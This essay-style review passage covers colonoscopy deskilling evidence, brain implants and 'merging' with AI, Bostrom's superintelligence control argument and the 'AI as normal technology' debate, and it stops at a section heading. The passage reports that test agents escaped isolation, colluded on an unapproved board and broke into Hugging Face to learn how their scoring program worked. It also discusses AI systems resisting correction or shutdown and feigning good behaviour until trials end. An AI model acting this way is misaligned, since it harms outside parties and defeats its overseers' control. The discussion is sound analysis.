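Colonoscopy provides evidence about how AI tools affect skills that people already have. During the procedure, detection software can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, reports that randomised trials have consistently found that doctors detect more adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, while the software is on. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, examined what happens when doctors who have used such software work without it.

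Researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, 795 from the three months before the centres introduced AI software and 648 from the three months after. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. After adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.69, where 1 would mean no change. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could account for some of the fall.

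A Norwegian trial gives a reason to doubt that AI tools improve their users' own skills. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before using the software and 39.5% while using it. Afterwards the figure was 36.3%, which was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The six experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout. The researchers had expected both groups to improve with the software and to stay better without it.

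For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first phase and the last was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely. However, the Norwegian trial counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, while the software helps most with very small ones, so the results would not have shown whether doctors had become worse at spotting those. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing the software.

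Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with computer-aided detection software later performed better on their own, but they studied only six people. None of this is settled, but the evidence for a temporary gain is much stronger than the evidence for a permanent gain or loss.

### The case for merging

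These results pose a problem for the enhancement view. If AI systems keep improving and people don't, people will be able to contribute to fewer and fewer tasks. Advocates of merging with AI answer that people have to change too.

Advocates of linking brains to AI argue that AI will outpace unaided people, largely because the connection between brain and machine is slow. People think quickly, on this account, but typing and talking convey their ideas slowly, so a direct link would let them keep up. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, finds this reasoning in the plans of Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, which hopes that a faster link will bring about a symbiosis with AI. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* offers a political version of the argument. It holds that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that without a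 fusion of "man and machine" people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world.

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued for merging humans with AI more to avoid conflict than to gain speed. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", reasoning that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so everyone should want to be on one team. His loose definition of merging included both electrodes in the brain and a very close friendship with a chatbot.

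He also thought the merge had already begun, because "our phones control us" and social media feeds determine how people feel. In a footnote he added that he could "still wistfully remember" having an attention span, and that he was angry and unhappy more often. If this was an early stage of merging, it had made him less capable by his own account.

In *We're not in the merge*, Hudson (2017) replied that Altman assumed the machines would want to bring people with them. Even if they do, merging some people with some AI systems would leave other systems separate, and those might well be faster because they have no biological part to wait for. The conflict Altman feared could then break out between merged people and unmerged machines.

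### Neuralink and Merge Labs

Neuralink's implant is the best-known attempt at a direct link between brain and computer. *The Merge*, Vance's magazine profile of the first recipient, describes how it works. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Electrodes on the threads pick up the activity of nearby neurons, and software turns it into commands for a computer. Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down by an accident, received the first implant on 28 January 2024. Before that, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

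Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain later pulled back. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which draws on the company's own publications, reports that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made changes. It also reports the company's claim that the device has caused no serious adverse events. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and trials in four countries.

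By 25 November, Neuralink had more than 30 participants and permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study that gathers the evidence a company needs to sell a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will study the implant's long-term safety and whether it makes patients more independent in daily life. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the FDA has not approved the implant itself, which does not restore movement or natural speech.

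These patients show synergy with their computers, because neither could write a message alone. But the implant restores an ability that most people already have. It would enhance a healthy person only if it worked better than a hand or a voice, and nobody has shown that yet in everyday use.

Altman's own company in this field, Merge Labs, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI took part in the funding, and describes Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the company's plan to detect the activity of neurons with ultrasound, and to put proteins into the neurons to strengthen the signal. Ultrasound penetrates several centimetres into the brain, while implanted electrodes reach only a few millimetres. The article's reporter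 is not a complete outsider, having introduced Altman to another of the founders.

Merge Labs has not said how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes that it would use gene therapy, but no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) reports that Merge Labs thinks of the project "in decades rather than years". One founder, Sumner Norman, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation lie on a continuum. That may be true of the equipment, but a device can restore a lost ability without coming close to creating a new one.

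### How fast the link is

Researchers can use numbers to test the claim that a slow link holds people back, although they count bits in different ways. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in all of them. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister put human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second, in tasks as different as typing and recalling memorised facts.

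These figures conflict less than they seem to. Coupé and colleagues measured how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it. A listener who also knows the topic and the rest of the sentence can predict each syllable much more accurately, so each one gives them less information. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a letter of ordinary English carries about one bit for a reader who has read the preceding text. At 150 words a minute and five letters a word, speech would carry 12.5 bits a second, which is close to Zheng and Meister's figure.

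Neuralink's speed figures also need careful interpretation. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that people without paralysis control a mouse at 8 to 10 bits a second, and that one participant exceeded 10 in his first week with the implant. This is progress from a 2017 Stanford study, in which three patients reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. But cursor tests usually treat every target as equally likely, and words are far more predictable, so these rates may overstate how much information a user conveys when writing.

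Estimates of how much information a person can send through a brain implant depend on how the information in each character is counted. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a person with a spinal cord injury who typed 110 characters a minute through an experimental implant. That is 9 bits a second if each character counts as a choice among 30 equally likely keys, but only 1.8 bits a second using Shannon's figure of one bit per letter.

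The comparison below uses one bit per letter and five letters per word. The rates for speech and reading are typical round numbers. The comparison assumes that the AI model produces 100 tokens a second, though speeds vary a good deal between models. A token is a fragment of text averaging about three quarters of a word.

| Channel | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental implant, typing (Scientific American) | 22 | 1.8 |
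| Neuralink implant, fastest typing (Tesla Mag) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech | 150 | 12.5 |
| Silent reading | 240 | 20 |
| One AI model | 4,500 | 375 |

On these assumptions, a single model produces text 30 times as fast as a person can speak, and more than 100 times as fast as anyone has typed with Neuralink's implant. An implant that matched the speed of speech would greatly help people who cannot talk, but it would not narrow the gap between the model and anyone who already speaks. The model also writes almost 19 times as fast as a person reads, so sending messages faster would not help a user keep up with its replies. And a company can run thousands of copies of the model at once.

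Musk expects implants to exceed past records by orders of magnitude. Paradromics' *Think Fast* already claims more than 200 bits a second for a rival implant. But this benchmark measures how much information the device can carry, which is different from how fast a person can communicate through it.

### Why a faster link need not bring faster thought or control

Jiang argues that advocates of merging treat several kinds of bandwidth as one. An implant records a certain amount of electrical activity. Software can recognise a smaller number of distinct brain states in that activity, and the person means to express only a few of those. Adding electrodes lets the implant record more, but it doesn't help the person decide what to say any faster.

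His example is a Rubik's cube. Turning one face takes precise control of many muscles, with constant corrections based on touch and sight. Yet a skilled solver makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next, and the body handles the rest. If most behaviour works like this, then 10 bits a second is roughly the speed at which people make decisions, and a faster connection to the brain would soon reach the same limit. Jiang repeats a half-joking remark by Zheng and Meister that a very advanced Neuralink might communicate about as fast as a telephone call.

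A reasonable reply is that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings that is never expressed. Jiang accepts that the size of any such stream is an open question. He doubts that it is orders of magnitude faster, partly because brain rhythms have kept much the same timing across mammals with very different brain sizes. He suggests that the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work at similar speeds in all these mammals. This argument is suggestive at best, since abstract thought might not have to keep time with muscles.

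Faster links would still be useful for other purposes. In another article, Paradromics estimates that coordinating the body's joints takes 465 bits a second, so someone who wants to move a robotic body naturally may need far more than 10 bits a second. Sending information into the brain could restore sight or touch. It would not necessarily give someone a skill such as piano playing, because a pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's own hands and years of practice.

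Software can also make a slow link seem faster by guessing. Phones already do this when they complete a word, and OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intentions from "limited and noisy signals" in the brain. But the brain also prepares words that a person decides not to say. Jiang thinks a decoded thought becomes someone's own expression only when they recognise and authorise it, and this takes time. If the software skips that step, messages go out faster but the person has less control over them.

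Even a perfect link between brain and machine would not give a person control over a more intelligent system. Someone playing chess against a grandmaster gains nothing from moving the pieces more quickly, because the hard part is choosing the move. A person supervising an AI system likewise has to understand what it is doing and think of a better instruction. If the machine part of a merged mind did that thinking, the person would be relying on the system they had hoped to supervise.

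Tesla Mag reports that in October 2026, Neuralink engineers spent 72 hours with a participant who had lost his speech. They built a feature that lets him think "Hey Neuralink" and name a task, which an agent based on the AI model Grok then carries out on its own on his computer. A ten-word request contains only about 50 bits, and the agent does everything after that, though Neuralink presents the feature as a first glimpse of what a faster link could make possible. The feature is valuable for someone who cannot speak or type, but a person who can speak could give the same order aloud.

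### Whether the merged person would survive

The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in *Artificial You* (2019) that even if engineers could replace parts of a brain with faster electronics, or copy a whole mind into a computer, the person who accepted might not survive. Enthusiasts usually assume that a person is a pattern of information, like a computer file, and survives as long as something keeps running it. Schneider objects that a scan could leave the original brain intact, which would result in two people with the same pattern. They could not both be the original person, and the one with the original brain has the better claim. It is hard to see how destroying that brain during the scan would make the copy the original person.

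She adds that enhancement changes the pattern. Pattern theorists therefore have to explain which changes a person can survive. If the theory allowed every change, a person could turn into anything and still count as the same person.

Derek Parfit had given an earlier reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined that surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body, and that both patients wake up with the person's memories and character. They are two people, so they can't both be identical to the original. But if only one transplant had worked, most of us would say that the person had survived, and it would be odd if a second success made the outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. This connection includes memories of past experiences and intentions that someone later acts on, and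 it can have any cause. On this view, a copy might not be you, but having one could be about as good as ordinary survival.

Parfit's view of survival supports uploading more than radical enhancement. He distinguished direct connections, which come in degrees, from continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connections from day to day. Gradual enhancement could preserve such a chain, as growing up does. A sudden change to a mind that no longer cares about its old projects would break it, and Parfit's view gives no reason to call that survival.

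Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a merger between humans and AI, expects intelligence to expand "a millionfold" by 2045, according to R&D World. If most of that intelligence is in machines, the biological brain will contribute about a millionth of the total. The person will then have become either a million times more intelligent or a tiny part of something else, depending on how much of their memory and character shapes the whole.

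Both sides of this argument also assume that the electronics would be conscious. Schneider thinks nobody yet knows whether microchips could support experience. If they can't, even a perfect upload would talk about its childhood without consciously remembering it, and Parfit's reply would offer no comfort. Someone with a terminal illness might reasonably take the gamble anyway, but a healthy person has much more to lose.

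### The charge that merging would end the human species

Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that the outcome Altman considers good, in which people merge with AI, would itself be an extinction because humanity would disappear completely. Altman did write in *The Merge* that people will be the first species "to design our own descendants". But he offered a successful merge as the alternative to serving as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fading away, so he apparently saw it as a way for humanity to continue.

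Who is right depends partly on what has to continue. If everyone merged and survived in the sense that matters to Parfit, the biological species might end without anyone dying. Someone who values the human species for its own sake could still regret that, but it would be very different from a disaster that killed everyone. If Schneider's fears are correct, however, merging would kill everyone who did it, perhaps without anyone noticing. Writers who regard AI as humanity's legitimate heir might accept even that, but Altman's promise of "one team" would have failed.

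Truthdig's charge also assumes that everyone would merge. Altman's post does not say that everyone must, and the human species would still exist if some people did not. But his argument for merging is based on competition. If merged people could do far more than others, employers would prefer them, and an unmerged person might find it hard to earn a living or to understand the decisions that governed their life. Many people could then accept an operation that they would have refused if their neighbours had also refused.

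## The argument that superintelligence is a control problem

The case for merging assumes that people will otherwise have to compete with machines more capable than themselves. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained why such a machine might be dangerous even if its makers meant no harm and it felt no hostility. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already defended the first two premises. The whole argument runs roughly like this:

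1. Almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
2. Almost any final goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal and gather resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
3. The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get its way whatever anyone else does.
4. Its makers will find it hard to give it a final goal that protects people from what it does under premise 2.
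5. Therefore a superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

Short versions of the argument often leave out premise 4, but that premise is necessary. Premise 1 is as compatible with a superintelligence that cares about human welfare as with one that cares about paperclips, so it gives no reason to expect the second.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He thinks it can vary independently of an agent's final goals, which are the things the agent pursues for their own sake. A machine could therefore use superhuman skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

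Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent without acting morally. This answers the natural objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it, as Yudkowsky once assumed. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or it might be brilliant at planning without ever forming those beliefs.

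He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as idealised mathematical agents and as physical machines.

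These arguments all concern what is possible, but companies do not choose their systems' goals at random. Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the digits of pi than one that cares about human welfare. That was more plausible when people imagined programmers writing the goal in code. Developers now train models on vast amounts of human writing, which might make concern for people easier to instil than an obsession with pi. But a model can explain kindness without being kind, and developers cannot yet confirm which goals their training has produced. The change in method therefore does not refute premise 4, although the contrast between simple and complex goals now supports it less.

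It is also unclear whether real systems have final goals in the sense the argument requires. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) notes that Bostrom never seems to define the term in his book, and that he supposes an AI could have stable, overwhelming goals. A system whose aims changed between conversations would be unpredictable, but it would not pursue one plan for decades.

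### Why different goals lead to the same means

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips next year has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips with a different one. It may therefore resist its makers' attempts to correct it. Bostrom considers preserving the goal more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself can pursue the same goal whichever copy keeps running.

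The other means on his list are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The argument therefore includes enhancement, but as something the machine has reason to do to itself.

Even a modest goal can have this result. Suppose a machine has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could count them again, then build better instruments and check once more. Each check adds a little less certainty than the last, but the machine has no reason to stop unless checking interferes with its other goals. This assumes the machine maximizes its chance of success. If a 99% chance were enough, it could stop after the first count.

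Bostrom also names exceptions to the convergence thesis. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust its promises, and one with good advisers might not need more intelligence. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva finds a rock to settle on and then digests part of its own brain. He adds that rival superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody fully understands.

An agent can also have a reason to do something and not do it. More money would help most people with almost any project, yet few rob banks, because they have other values and would probably get caught. A superintelligence would be more dangerous than a person with ordinary ambitions only if it lacked such values, as premise 4 suggests it might, and could expect to succeed, as premise 3 suggests.

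### How one system could gain a decisive advantage

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each round of improvement would be harder than the last. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the question as a simple equation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does most of this work itself, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows linearly. Bostrom thought rapid growth more likely than slow growth, and rapid growth would help a single project pull far ahead of its rivals. The equation alone doesn't show which outcome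 is more likely, because only experience can show how recalcitrance changes.

A system without a decisive advantage has good reason to cooperate. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would behave well as long as it depended on people. If it came to expect that destroying them would yield more digits, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Good conduct by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one will act, although misbehaviour is more informative. This makes the argument hard to refute by observation, because a friendly machine and a patient hostile one would look the same at first.

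### Two principal-agent problems

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and who often knows more about the work. A homeowner who hires a builder faces this problem. In the 2014 book, Bostrom identified two such problems in creating a superintelligence.

Bostrom described two problems that arise when one party relies on another whose goals may differ. The first is between the project's sponsors and the people who build the system. A sponsor might want years of testing while an engineer wants the credit for finishing first. Bostrom considered this a familiar problem, which employers already manage with contracts, supervision and careful hiring. The second, the control problem itself, is between the project and the superintelligence. Ordinary methods may fail here because an agent that understands the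 purpose of a trial period can behave well until it ends.

He divided the possible solutions into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by confining it or restricting its intelligence. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals.

Capability control makes a system less useful, since a system that cannot affect the world cannot cure disease. Its makers can let it answer questions, but then it can influence whoever reads the answers. Bostrom thought such limits could help for a while, but that the makers would eventually have to give the system the right motives.

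One way to give a superintelligence the right values would be to write them down, which is difficult because people disagree about them and overlook exceptions. Another would be to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, an approach Yudkowsky proposed and called coherent extrapolated volition. A third would be to enhance a mind that already has decent values, such as a human one.

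Even if both principal-agent problems were solved, the superintelligence would do only what its sponsors wanted, which could be very bad for everyone else. Bostrom discussed whose interests a superintelligence should serve, but neither of his two problems covers the relation between the sponsors and the public. People who call the control problem humanity's problem treat humanity as a single principal, though in practice the principal would be a company or a government. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, thinks the danger lies entirely with the people in control: "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists."

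The control view also changes the question people ask about their future. In "Transhumanist Values", Bostrom asked what we should become, and wrote about the goods that people might discover if they had greater capacities. A decade later he was asking how people could stay in charge of a superintelligence. He had not given up the earlier hope, since a superintelligence that people controlled could help them pursue it. But in the later argument it is the machine that becomes more capable, while people stay mostly as they are now.

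### Fuller's complaint about the missing cyborgs

Steve Fuller noticed this shift in a 2015 essay for IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded. He called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He wrote that Bostrom's argument needs a sharp distinction between humans and superintelligent machines, and asked where the cyborgs were. If people can join their minds to machines, "human" need not mean a member of Homo sapiens, and a superintelligence might count as human.

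Bostrom had considered brain-computer interfaces in the book and ranked them below machine intelligence as a path to superintelligence. Surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, so healthy people would need a large benefit to accept it, but they can get most of the benefits from devices outside the body. The main difficulty is making sense of data rather than getting it into the brain, which already receives nearly ten million bits a second from the eye. People also could not simply download one another's thoughts, because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

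The record of brain implants since then mostly supports him. Even if merging worked, it would leave separate machines to control, as Hudson pointed out in his reply to Altman.

Fuller is also wrong that Bostrom refuses to consider human minds outside human bodies. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a digital mind copied from a person might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent. He warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives.

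Fuller also objects that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat, when catastrophe can also be an opportunity. He follows Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who planned for life after a nuclear war. Fuller argues that people should imagine that some disasters have already happened and redesign the world so that life could carry on. He considers a disaster much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. His advice makes sense only for a disaster with survivors, though, and Bostrom's argument is about a machine with reasons to remove anyone who could interfere.

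Near the end of the essay, Fuller makes a better point, that people tend to want whatever future they consider likely because wanting it makes them feel secure. They might therefore keep formal control over their machines while their wishes adapt to what the machines offer. Bostrom takes the principal's wishes as given in his two principal-agent problems, so they do not cover this case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

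In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that there were about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

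The incident supports premise 2. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and as far as METR could tell, they did not value the attack for its own sake. They attacked it to get information that would help them with something else, and Bostrom had predicted that agents with many different goals would seek information. The support is limited because these agents were already taking part in a hacking test, so attacking a real company was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for a system assigned to count sand.

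The incident also shows that the second principal-agent problem can arise long before superintelligence. For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. This also gives some support to premise 4, although flaws in the barriers around the agents may have contributed more than flaws in their goals.

The break-in is no evidence for premise 3, because the agents gained no decisive advantage and OpenAI was able to contain them once it knew. It also neither strengthens nor weakens premise 1, since an agent's interest in its test score is little evidence of what a superintelligence might ultimately want. Wanting to understand a scoring program doesn't require a wish to survive or to hold power.

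### The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a separate superintelligent agent. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern people have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool and argue that it is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use it.

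Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing. For people to lose control, AI systems would have to turn those capabilities into power and then use that power against human interests. Bostrom and those who agree with him doubt that anyone could stop the systems from gaining power, so they try to prevent its harmful use through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining power, by giving each one only the access it needs and making its actions reversible where possible.

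Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a paperclip maximiser would get the chance to do much harm. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. Bostrom would answer that a deceptive system would pass the early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to make it easier to detect.

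The break-in at Hugging Face partly fits this account, because the misbehaviour came to light during testing and OpenAI contained the agents. But Narayanan and Kapoor assume that failures in early tests are fairly safe, and this failure harmed a company outside the test.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people who use AI is a version of the enhancement view, and some of the evidence goes against it. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a chess player can hardly do better than to follow the machine, but they expect few other important tasks to be like chess. Most experiments use short, self-contained tasks, so the pooled results can't show whether organisations equipped with AI would lose to an AI acting alone.

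They also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. An AI that was better than professionals at raising money for charity would not refute the prediction about persuasion, because people often give willingly.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), several forecasters who expect superintelligence soon replied that the concept makes sense. They argue that some differences in intelligence are so large that the choice of measure doesn't matter. It may be impossible to say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. They accept that luck limits how well anyone can predict elections, but see no reason to think the best human teams have already reached that limit.

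They agree that control without alignment is useful while AI systems are about as capable as people. For more capable systems, they compare ordinary cybersecurity with espionage. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency, and intelligence agencies also worry about the loyalty of their own staff. On this view, the main mistake is relying on a superintelligence that wants to harm the people who use it.

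The two sides also disagree about uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show its true probability to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid whose path astronomers have not yet measured precisely, and contrast it with nuclear war, whose risk more observation is unlikely to settle. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too, and that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe. The second point is sound, since astronomers would not ignore a possible impact while they were still measuring the asteroid's path. But Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to act, by building resilience so that societies can recover from many kinds of shock.

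The disagreement affects who should hold the most powerful AI. Someone who fears an uncontrollable superintelligence will want to limit it to a few trusted bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spread it widely, because they fear companies and governments that use AI for their own ends. Limiting AI to a few bodies could make that kind of abuse easier, while spreading it widely could make a superintelligence harder to control.

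In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. A machine that improved its own design would still need permission to run a drug trial, and they do not think self-improvement would overcome such limits. They also wrote that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard. The break-in ten months later is evidence against that, at least for the precautions one leading company was taking.

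In a footnote, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves. The finding that Anthropic's development had doubled in speed within a year is far from proof that such self-improvement has begun, since companies can also speed up by spending more or hiring more people.

Another reply, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may well be so, but it doesn't make the essay false. Experience in medicine gives the essay some support. In Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton once said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, which now uses more than 250 AI models, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%. This is good evidence that hospitals change slowly and still need people, but much weaker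 evidence about a system whose effects would not depend on hospitals adopting it.

### Attempts to join the two views

In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed what he called humanist superintelligence, very advanced AI that always serves people, usually by working on particular problems such as medical diagnosis or clean energy. He contrasted it with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could guarantee the safety of something designed to keep getting smarter than they are.

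Suleyman's proposal shares the enhancement view's purpose, but it adopts limits from the control view and relies heavily on what Bostrom calls capability control. A system that surpasses every doctor at diagnosis but can do little else is not a superintelligence in the usual sense, so Suleyman would avoid much of the control problem by building something less general. That could be sensible, but it would not protect Microsoft or anyone else if a competitor built a general superintelligence.

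Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further in November 2026. According to Common Dreams, he warned that people might lose control of a self-improving AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and asked the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. He wanted technology that gives all humans "greater agency and empowerment".

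Bostrom feared that a machine would take control, but people could also hand control over. A machine needs no decisive advantage if people give it their decisions one at a time because it decides faster or better. Each machine could be obedient, and each user free to switch it off, while people as a group gradually lost the knowledge they would need to manage without the machines. Fuller's worry about wishes that adapt to technology applies here too. Wang's own company promises an agent that works around the clock on its user's health and finances, so the company would have to explain which decisions it wants people to keep.

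Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's post. But he pointed out, Common Dreams reports, that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated an international agreement with China. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September that would ban the development of superintelligence. A ban would replace the problem of controlling superintelligence with the problem of controlling the companies and countries that still wanted to build it.

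## The proposal to enhance humans before building superintelligence

Some of the people who want a halt to AI development also have a plan for using the time. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An essay in its online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, describes what they currently consider the most promising way forward after that:

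1. Governments shut down frontier AI development.
2. Biotechnology makes some people more intelligent than the best scientists of the past.
3. Those people work on alignment for years or decades.
4. Once they know how to make a superintelligence safe, they build one.

In this plan, human enhancement is a means of controlling AI, and AI does little of the enhancing. Yudkowsky and Soares are very uncertain that the plan would work and want people to explore other approaches too. They are firmer about the order of the steps and say the plan can't run alongside AI development, because enhanced researchers could not win a race against AI companies.

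### Why the plan needs smarter people

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is solvable, but people are not yet intelligent enough to tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who kept fooling themselves about how close they were to making gold. People can usually recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a mistaken theory of alignment could kill everyone the first time someone relied on it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it does.

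Many AI researchers would rather have an AI solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve it would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its solution.

The hope about self-knowledge seems to me the weakest part of the case if one takes their own example seriously.

Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, but he spent his last decades on a unified theory that never succeeded. Even with his intelligence, he evidently couldn't tell which of his ideas would work. Someone two steps beyond him in intelligence might do better, but there is no known example of such a person.

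### Why an enhanced person might be safer than a machine

Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned". A modestly enhanced person would still have a human brain, with roughly the same emotions and social motives as everyone else. The plan also only requires people to become clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, not to become one.

Vinge's worry about evolved human competitiveness applies to enhanced people too. Some human motives are bad, but they are familiar, and societies have long experience of restraining clever, ambitious people. Enhanced people also can't copy themselves overnight, so they would find it much harder than a machine to gain a decisive advantage.

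Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a power grab by enhanced humans is a reasonable worry. They expect the risk to be manageable if the people chosen for enhancement are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Those conditions suit adults better than embryos, which have no record of altruism. A child conceived to work on alignment might also prefer to do something else.

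### What embryo selection could add

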